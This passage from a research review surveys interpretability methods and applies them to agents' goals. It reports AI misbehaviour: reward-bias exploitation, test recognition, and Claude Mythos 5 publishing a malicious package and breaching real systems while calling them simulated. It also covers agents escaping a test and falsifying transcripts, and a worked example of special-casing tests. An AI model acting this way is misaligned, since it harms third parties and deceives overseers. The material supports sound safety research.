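Choosing the most influential features, regardless of label, succeeded in only 4.2 percent of the swaps between capitals. In three of the four sets, the random control features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, so measuring only whether that answer disappeared would have made the random features look better.

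The success rates are best cases, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and searched for a strength that worked. They did the same for the random features. One combination changes only the features for the answer, so success with it confirms the label "Austin" but doesn't show that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. All the prompts were two-hop questions, tested on a single small model.

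AI agents can do more of the work than fixed rules can. Lin and colleagues describe a tool that lets a coding agent, such as Claude Code, repeat an interpretability study on another model and submit the results. An early draft replication covered six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They also report an experiment in which Claude worked autonomously to improve sparse autoencoders, using a benchmark of 16,000 artificial features with known answers. Known answers are useful because an agent can produce plausible labels faster than anyone can check them, and Goel and colleagues' test showed that such labels can reveal little about a feature's effect.

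### The case for ordinary neurons

Much of this expense comes from training transcoders and sorting their features. If the model's own neurons are good enough units, researchers can skip the transcoders. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued for this in two publications in autumn 2026.

In October, Cammarata challenged the view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Early evidence for that view came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also questions a famous example of superposition in the model, a car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons,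 on the grounds that no later neuron reads that combination.

Cammarata suggests instead that neurons branch out from one concept into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could mistake its responses for an arbitrary mixture.

For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that split each neuron into two halves, its positive activity and its negative activity. About 90 percent of these halves had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. The essay mentions similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to later work. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how much weak activity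 one counts and on what counts as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in each forward pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

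AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A judge model given these descriptions was 95 percent accurate at telling text that activates a neuron from random text. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and put back activity that a model simulated from the description. For strong activity, this undid 73 percent of the damage that such a method could repair.

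The 95 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. The other results are harder to dismiss, but they mostly concern neurons when they are strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features on the texts that activate them most, but did noticeably worse when the examples came from the full range of activity. Graphs built from neurons also had lower replacement scores than graphs built from the Gemma Scope transcoders, at the numbers of active units researchers normally use.

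The case for neurons may get stronger with scale. A network with more neurons apparently has room for more specialised ones. In late layers, transcoder features that closely match a neuron accounted for 57.9 percent of feature activity in the smallest Gemma 3 model tested and 82.8 percent in the largest. However, the transcoders had the same width for every model, which explains at least part of the growth in the number of such features. In a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, the best-matching neuron responded most strongly to the right two-word phrase in 20.1 percent of cases, compared with almost none in ordinary models.

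A graph of neurons doesn't require training a substitute, but it grows with the length of the text, as a graph of features does. A separate explanation is still needed for why the model attended to one token and not another.

### Models trained to have small circuits

OpenAI has instead changed the model itself, training weight-sparse transformers in which most weights are held at zero during training, so each neuron connects to only a few others. This leaves far fewer connections to follow when tracing a value. Those connections belong to the original model rather than to a substitute that could compute the value by a different method.

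In April 2026, Lin and colleagues released a viewer for one of these models, which handles only Python code. It shows which channels of the residual stream each neuron reads from and writes to. A neuron's positive and negative activations are both meaningful. For example, one neuron's activation is most positive on the keyword "for" and most negative on the function "sorted". Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are examining single weights of the same model. They set a weight to zero, see where the predictions change, and try to write a short program that predicts when the weight matters.

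Lin and colleagues warn that their release is not fully validated. The larger limitation is that these circuits explain a model OpenAI trained to be readable. A conventional model may solve the same task differently, so this approach would help with a large general-purpose model only if a company were willing to train one this way.

### When a value leaves the forward pass

A model can carry a value from one forward pass to later ones in several ways, including by writing it in its output. If it writes "the product is 9", later passes can read the 9 from the text. An attribution graph for a later token then ends at the written 9, so a researcher has to trace the value further back in the graph for the pass that produced it. Changing the written digit is an easy way to test whether the model uses it.

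The computed value can also stay in the states of earlier positions without appearing in the text. At each layer, attention stores a key vector and a value vector for each position in the KV cache, and later positions read them. If the model computes 9 at layer 20 while reading the question, a later token can retrieve it at around layer 20 or above, but not at layer 5, because the model hasn't computed the 9 by that layer.

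Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer, give the model more positions for this kind of hidden computation. They don't add layers, so filler supplied by the researcher doesn't increase the number of steps the model can perform in sequence.

### Hidden work on a row of dots

In July 2026, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 on four kinds of question. They placed dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer, and found that accuracy rose on all of them:

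| Task | Example or form | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, added | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of a name | The capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | A chain of values for invented variables | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

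Filler placed before the question did not help, and scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. With filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 attended less to the question and more to the dots, which in turn attended to the question.

When the model added two facts correctly, the logit lens showed the first number early in the filler dots and the second later on. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not, so it had retrieved the facts but failed to add them. A Jacobian lens showed all three values at the same layers and positions as the logit lens. For the equations, the values appeared across the dots in the same order of depth as in a single pass without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value became readable just before the model wrote it.

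To test whether the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues copied the KV cache at the filler positions from one question (the donor) into another that differs in one fact. With 100 dots, the donor question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 on average, but it became the model's answer in only 13 percent of cases, and in 6.4 percent for the equations. The filler therefore influences the answer, but information from the rest of the prompt still reaches the answer position by other routes.

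In questions with two facts, transplanting only the 12 filler positions where the first number was readable produced 93 percent of the rank change produced by transplanting the entire filler. Transplanting the other 41 positions had much less effect. In this case, the readout correctly identified where the model stores the number it uses.

The researchers then tried to recover hidden values without knowing them in advance. Their procedure applies the logit lens to every filler position in the upper half of the network, subtracts the average reading over all questions, and adds up the scores for each token. Another language model, which doesn't see the question, receives the top 50 tokens and guesses what the model was working on. On questions the models got right, the true values were among the top two candidates this often:

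| Task and model | Directly in the list | After Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the list |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Last letter, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Last letter, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

The second column partly reflects Sonnet's own knowledge. Sonnet still answered 39.2 percent of two-fact questions correctly, down from 82.3 percent, when the researchers replaced both numbers in DeepSeek's list with random ones. The list also contains words such as "tungsten", from which Sonnet can work out an atomic number. The equations are the cleanest case because their invented variables offer no such clues. The lens alone found the value in 82 percent of them.

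Prefilled dots are artificial, but a model can also produce filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, did so in 71 percent of attempts when told not to reason in words. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7 to 39.2 percent with dots and to 45.8 percent with counting. Brauer and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with values that have a name and to models that don't hide them. Plans, and computations that a model has learned to disguise, may be harder to read.

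### Thoughts that never become text

Some experimental models reason in continuous latent thoughts, feeding the final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Unlike filler tokens, each latent thought carries information from the last layer back to the first, so it adds depth to the computation without producing any text.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (February 2026), Liang and Pan studied a three-layer model that learned to imitate, in six latent thoughts, the effect of written reasoning on its hidden state. The task is to start with one number and repeatedly multiply by the next, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value is $6 \times 9 + 1 = 55$, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the answer is $5 \times 4 + 1 = 21$.

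On such two-step problems, the middle value was readable in all six thoughts. But when Liang and Pan corrupted an earlier input and restored one state at a time, only states at the start of the sequence recovered the right answer. Restoring the marker before the first thought could recover it fully. Restoring the first thought recovered it in about 80 percent of cases, the second in up to about 70 percent, and the last four in none. The last input took a separate route, directly to the answer position.

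In three-step chains, the model formed both middle values. In longer chains, even those of 31 steps, only the last one or two middle values were readable, and giving the model up to 20 thoughts didn't change this. When the modulus was a prime such as 41 instead of 50, accuracy dropped sharply and no middle value was readable in the thoughts.

Liang and Pan's explanation is that many steps with modulus 50 erase information. Multiplying by 10 turns 3, 8 and 13 all into 30, so the model no longer has to distinguish between them. Only 20 of the 49 possible multipliers preserve all the information, and the chance of four of those in a row is about 3 percent. The answer therefore depends mostly on the last few inputs. With a prime modulus, every multiplier preserves all the information, so the model would have to track the entire chain, and it mostly fails. Liang and Pan found the same contrast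 in a task without modular arithmetic, where they could directly set how much information each step erases. A missing value in a long chain may thus mean that the model validly computed the answer without it.

In larger models, it is less clear that latent thoughts have much effect on the answers. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied models with up to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics and other questions. A linear map could predict the hidden states of written reasoning steps from the latent thoughts, which they take as evidence that the thoughts are compressed versions of those steps. Yet removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7 percent of answers. Transplanting thoughts from another problem changed 2.5 percent, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95 percent.

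Chang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the thoughts guide the answer, partly because small edits to an early thought changed up to 24.1 percent of answers. But they chose the direction of those edits to favour the correct answer. Although the edits show that the model can respond to information placed in a thought, the removal and transplant results suggest that most of its answers don't depend on what the thoughts normally contain.

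## Plans and goals in models that act as agents

A language model works as an agent when it carries out a task in turns, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. A goal-relevant quantity is an internal value that steers those choices, such as a plan, a subgoal or an estimate of how someone will score the work. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) defines a broader category, the cognitive pattern, as any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. This would include the carry an agent computes when it adds two numbers before acting. A goal is narrower because it favours some actions over others across many situations.

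Goals are harder to trace than carries or bridge entities. Researchers can mark a readout of the carry in 47 + 36 as right or wrong because the correct value is 1, but there is no agreed correct value for an agent's goal. A goal may also have to last for hundreds of turns, while a carry matters for a digit or two. Researchers can use a lens to rank the word "Texas" among possible tokens, but no single token stands for "make the tests pass, even if the code doesn't work".

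The agent may not store its goal from one turn to the next. In a standard transformer, the hidden states depend only on the text so far, so a fresh copy of the model would compute the same states from the same transcript. The model can therefore recompute its goal at every token. If it does, changing the goal in one hidden state may have little effect, because the model recomputes the original goal from the unchanged text at later tokens.

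### An agent that aims at its tests

Suppose an agent has to repair a function that reads dates, and a set of automated tests checks the result. It can write a general repair, or it can add special cases for the exact dates in the tests. Suppose also that it rates each option by

$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,P(\text{the function works}) + w\,P(\text{the tests pass}),$$

where $w$ is the weight on passing the tests. For the general repair, the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. For the special cases, they are 0.05 and 0.95. The scores are then $0.6 - 0.1w$ and $0.05 + 0.9w$, so the special cases win once $w$ exceeds 0.55. If repeated failures push $w$ from 0.3 to 0.5, the agent's aim has shifted a good deal, but it still writes the general repair. Someone who watches only its actions would notice nothing yet.

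A probe might pick up the shift earlier. To train one, researchers need runs in which they know $w$, perhaps from agents deliberately trained to prioritize passing tests. In ordinary runs, $w$ would tend to rise with the number of failed tests, so the probe could predict it from that number alone. Lenses have a different problem, because "test" and "pass" should rank highly in any session about tests. A natural language autoencoder, which describes a hidden state in prose, could produce a description that includes an intention to satisfy the tests at any cost, but this might only be an inference from traces of the failed tests in the same state.

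Patching would give stronger evidence. Researchers could copy a hidden state from a run where $w$ is 0.6 into one where it is 0.3, and see whether the agent switches to special cases. The copied state might hold the decision to write special cases and not the weight that led to it, just as the supposed carry in Llama was probably a digit of the answer. To help separate the two, researchers could copy the state into a different task, where the easiest way to pass is to delete a failing test. The agent would be expected to delete the test if the state holds the weight, but there would be no reason to expect this if it holds only a decision about dates. Researchers would also have to measure how close the agent was to choosing the other action, because raising $w$ from 0.3 to 0.5 doesn't change the action even in an agent that uses $w$.

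An attribution graph could show, for example, how features for failed tests contribute to the first token of a special case, but not whether the agent had the same aim fifty turns earlier. Researchers can also edit the transcript instead of the hidden states, for instance by adding a message that the final check will use different dates. If the agent then returns to the general repair, its choice of the special case depended on passing the check. This method works on transcripts of any length, but it tests what the agent responds to without locating the value in the hidden states.

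### Planned rhymes

A planned rhyme is the closest thing to a goal that researchers have traced in detail. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku adds "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before the model writes the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" feed into these rhyme features, which then influence the words that lead up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, it ended the line with "habit". When they added features for "green", it ended the line with "green".

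*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar case in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but does not trace the route. After "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens shows "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model writes "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping the vector for "fight" with the one for "light" changes the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The planned word therefore affects the wording before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, as expected if the model is planning.

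Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot couplet experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. At the line break, the autoencoder's description of the model's hidden state mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, the carrots to cheese and "habit" to "house". They converted both versions back into hidden states and added the difference to the model's state at the line break. With a strong enough edit, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

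An experiment in the J-lens work comes closer to an agent's decision. Claude receives a prompt containing a history of choices between A and B, ending with A, and a statement that the last outcome made it happy or sad. It must consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. The prompt names both strategies, but at its end the lens strongly shows only the appropriate one, with words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the vectors for these words between the two versions reversed the model's choice in both directions.

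This is a causal test of a goal-relevant quantity, the strategy. But the strategy is easy to trace because the prompt supplies the two options, each has a one-word name, and the choice follows immediately. A planned rhyme is nearly as easy to trace because the plan is a single word, it lasts for one line, and the resulting text shows whether the model carried it out.

### An agent in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent in mazes where the best moves can be calculated. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It reads each maze as text, with one token per square, and moves one step at a time towards a goal square. The mazes range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

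Some of the agent's behaviour already suggested an aim that nobody had set. When a maze contained a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games.

To find out what the agent represents, they trained probes on the residual stream at three formatting tokens just before the model starts its written reasoning. Each probe received the hidden state and a square's coordinates, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On 11 by 11 mazes, a small neural network probe classified 75.7 percent of squares correctly, and a linear probe 39.1 percent. The neural network probe usually identified the squares holding the agent and the goal, but also marked neighbouring squares as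 possible locations. Its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the correct square, even in the largest mazes. The accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75 to 60 percent after the model had written out its reasoning.

The maze is in the prompt, so these maps mostly reflect the input. They are more informative if their errors explain the agent's wrong moves. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the map decoded at that point. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of direction toward the goal.

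That figure needs a baseline, because a wrong move is often optimal for some slightly different maze, and randomly distorted maps might explain many of the same errors. The decoded maps also explained the agent's moves less well overall than the real maze did, with 82.5 percent of moves optimal for the decoded map and about 87 percent for the real maze. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal reversed this order, but it also makes more moves count as optimal.

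A second decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves from the hidden states of the same three tokens. It predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't base one prediction on another. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5 percent after it. For longer plans it was more accurate before the reasoning, when it got the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases and the first seven in 3.8 percent. Arghal and colleagues infer that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the maze towards its next move.

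The first-move results are well above guessing, but the 7.3 percent accuracy for five moves may reflect little more than a tendency to go straight. Random guessing, which would get five moves right only 0.1 percent of the time, is a weak baseline because moves in a maze are not independent. If an agent repeats its previous move 70 percent of the time, a decoder that picks a random direction and predicts it for all five moves would be right in $0.25 \times 0.7^4$, or 6 percent, of cases.

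The researchers also patched in activations from mazes where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the formatting tokens had no effect on the agent's moves. Patches changed the moves only when they covered every layer at once, at either the maze tokens or the last token before the move. Replacing all layers at the maze tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different maze, and replacing all layers at the last token can copy the chosen move. The map could therefore be decoded with probes at positions where patching gave no evidence that the agent uses it. Arghal and colleagues describe the patching as preliminary and leave open whether the map causally affects the agent's moves.

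### Predicting success and summarising turns

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to progress than to a plan. They used Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned to act as an agent in two text-based simulations, one of household tasks and one of science experiments. In one run, the agent has to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It searches the shelves sensibly, but then tries to take the roll from a drawer that doesn't exist, and fails. The run's outcome alone doesn't show which step went wrong.

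To score a step, the researchers let the agent continue from that point many times and recorded how well the task turned out. A step from which seven of ten continuations succeed would score 0.7. They then turned the scores into labels by comparing each step with a reference set of successful ones. If $\alpha$ measures how unlike the successful steps a step is, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{\text{number of reference steps with a score of at least } \alpha \;+\; 1}{\text{number of reference steps} + 1}.$$

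If three of 99 reference steps are at least as unusual as the step being tested, $p$ is 4/100. This is below a threshold of 0.05, so the step counts as failing. If new successful steps resemble the reference set, this rule wrongly labels at most 5 percent of them as failures.

Linear probes distinguished successful from failing steps with high accuracy in different layers, at different points in a task, and on tasks unlike those in training. In preliminary tests, pushing the model's hidden states towards the direction for success helped the agent complete more tasks.

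The steering tests whether the direction can improve performance, not whether the agent normally uses an estimate of its own success. A probe could predict success well by detecting an invalid action or an unhelpful reply from the simulation, both of which are in the text. The chance of success also differs from the goal. In the coding example, a probe trained on test results would predict success for an agent about to pass its tests by special-casing them.

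In a long transcript, a sparse autoencoder produces too many feature activations to read. If 100 features are active per token, a 500-token turn produces 50,000 activations. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates – June 2026*, averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn and trained an autoencoder on the averages, which reduces the count in this example to 100.

One study tried turn-averaged features on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. The turn-averaged features remained useful on turns 150 times longer than the average training turn.

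Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged turn-averaged and ordinary features on a larger set of turns. It preferred the turn-averaged features as a description 77 percent of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it was correct 74 percent of the time with the turn-averaged features and 95 percent with the ordinary ones, because the ordinary features often name specific words. These comparisons test the quality of the descriptions and don't include an intervention.

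Averaging also discards the order of events. A feature with strength 50 on one token of a 500-token turn has the same average as one with strength 0.1 throughout. An aim that appears briefly before a decision could therefore look like faint background, and the average alone can't show whether it came before or after the decision. These features seem better suited to finding turns worth examining than to tracing what happened in them.

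### Audits of Claude models

Auditors usually look for goal-relevant quantities in hidden states because these might not appear in a model's output. Anthropic has tested the J-lens on two models that it trained to misbehave. One had learned to suit its answers to the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in that model, and "secretly" and "trick" in the other, which tended to write malicious code. Because both models had known problems, the tests are a useful check on whether the lens can find such quantities, but they don't measure how often the same words appear in readouts from harmless models.

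In ordinary Claude models under safety tests, the lens has shown words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" that were not explicit in the output. It has also sometimes shown "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers deleted the vectors for "fake" and "fictional", the model in some cases behaved maliciously where it hadn't before. This suggests that its good behaviour partly depended on recognising the test. However, removing any active vectors can disturb a model, so the result needs comparing with the effect of deleting unrelated vectors. The experiment also doesn't trace how this recognition leads to better behaviour.

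Natural language autoencoders have helped with audits before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one transcript with a Russian answer, the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly identified the user's first language as Russian. The model still answered in Russian after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne" in the prompt. They then searched the training data and found the likely cause: prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original languages. The training data confirmed the hypothesis that the descriptions had suggested, so the result doesn't depend on every detail of the descriptions being true.

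It is harder to confirm independently that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this suspicion more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. A valid measure would show this pattern, but so would descriptions that pick up artificial details in the prompt, whether or not the model acts on them. In a later audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about how its answers would be graded during training without writing this down, which is close to the aim in the coding example. In a separate toy setting, the researchers edited such a description, converted the change into a vector, and used it to change which answers Opus 4.6 treated as likely to earn a reward.

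The descriptions can also be wrong about checkable facts. For a passage that mentions a dynasty, the autoencoder may name a king who isn't in the text. Themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't. But recurrence only protects against random errors. If the autoencoder tends to describe any careful argument as a rationalisation, it will do so at many tokens in a row.

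In one benchmark, AI agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. Agents with access to an autoencoder found the root cause more often than those without one, and sometimes did so without seeing the training data. This shows that the autoencoder's descriptions are useful for generating hypotheses, even if some are false.

### What Claude represented during real attacks

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter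 a security company's database.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet around it as simulated. The quantity relevant to its goals is whether it represented its targets as real. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1 percent of its actions.

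Anthropic applied two readouts to the transcript. The first, the template lens (T-lens), measures how closely a hidden state resembles the average state just before a given word. By this measure, words of doubt such as "probably" were elevated at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in matched text. The second, an autoencoder, gave descriptions such as "the network is real" for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, though the surrounding written text contained no doubt about the simulation.

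The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. In 4 percent of the answers where it said the environment was simulated and its actions were harmless, the autoencoder's descriptions showed stable signs of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that there may be an innocent explanation, since the model could simply have been writing an argument for continuing. It considers the readouts inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

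The other incident with such signs involved an unnamed research model. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not attack a target it knew to be real, but it carried on in 210 of those 225. The autoencoder gave stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable signs in answers where the model recognised real targets and stopped. This comparison helps, but the signs are so rare that their absence means little unless the model stopped in many answers.

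The causal evidence comes from editing the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45 percent of runs, about the same share as before the edit. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet completely stopped the original upload plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of runs.

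So the model's written statements about whether the target was real could change a great deal without changing its actions. One explanation is that the model had a hidden belief that differed from the one it wrote. Another is that it represented the target as possibly real but gave that possibility little weight, like the coding agent whose choice doesn't change until $w$ crosses a threshold. The readouts are consistent with both explanations. To test this directly, researchers could strengthen the internal representation of "real" at that decision, without changing the text, and check whether the upload rate falls as it does after the explicit statement.

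The assessment also contains hints that the model worked out its aims afresh from the text. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of runs when it came last in the transcript, but in only 40 percent when three turns had followed it. After software condensed the long transcript for the second time, the share of the model's answers about real-world harm that acknowledged a possible impact jumped from near zero to about 40 percent. A fixed internal belief would probably not depend so strongly on how recent or how condensed the text was.

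The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in its own tests. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked in these simulations even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This is again behavioural evidence of a gap between what the model says and what it does.

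In the best-known incident of the year, investigators had no readings from inside the models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in the 91-page report by the independent evaluator METR. METR relied on about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of those it evaluated. The investigators couldn't query the main model, so nobody outside OpenAI could have tested a hypothesis about its goals by rerunning it.

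### Less readable reasoning and a change of strategy

Both of the largest industry teams in the field have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and measuring progress by experiment. One of the team's reasons, which Henry quotes, is that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long written reasoning.

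Lindsey explains a similar shift by Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). The team used to focus mainly on fully understanding a network's mechanisms, through its parts and their interactions. It now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

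One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and also cites OpenAI's Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor. Written reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads transcripts after the event and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the monitor, too, accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

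Reading text still works in many cases. The same monitor would have caught the other incidents in the assessment, and Anthropic's real-time blocking monitors reliably caught this behaviour in tests. OpenAI has said that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it wasn't running. In its own investigation, Anthropic trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers more than the readouts, partly because researchers have less experience with readouts. The decline in monitorability is a good reason to develop internal monitoring, but today's readouts aren't accurate enough to replace the text.

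The strongest evidence for the pragmatic approach is the discovery of the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's Russian answers, which the researchers could fix without tracing any route through the model. The approach works well when something outside the model can confirm a readout. No such check exists for whether Mythos 5 represented its targets as real, and Anthropic remained unsure after examining the readouts. A team that measures progress by solved problems may also come to prefer problems with clear answers.

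Some researchers still pursue the older aim of explaining behaviour through a model's own parts, as in Goodfire's study of neurons and OpenAI's models with few connections. Lange's point that matching outputs don't prove matching steps applies here too, so a claim about an agent's goal needs evidence about the steps. If researchers knew which components produced the "this is real" signal in Mythos 5 and which later ones read it, they could tell whether the signal influenced the attack or only described the text.

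Nobody can currently trace an agent's whole run in this way. The Mythos 5 transcript has 1,881 actions, and reading a single graph for each would take a person about 1,900 to 3,800 hours. Researchers would do better to trace a few decisions, such as the commitment to upload the package. They would first have to find those decisions, probably with the readouts that take less effort.

An agent's complete mechanism might also contain no single goal. In the definition Betley uses, particular contexts can activate a cognitive pattern, and an agent may have many such patterns. The agent's apparent aim could then come from one pattern that favours finishing the task, another that repeats recent behaviour, and a third that avoids harm when the text mentions real people. A full circuit diagram would include all three, but someone would still have to work out how they combine over hundreds of turns.
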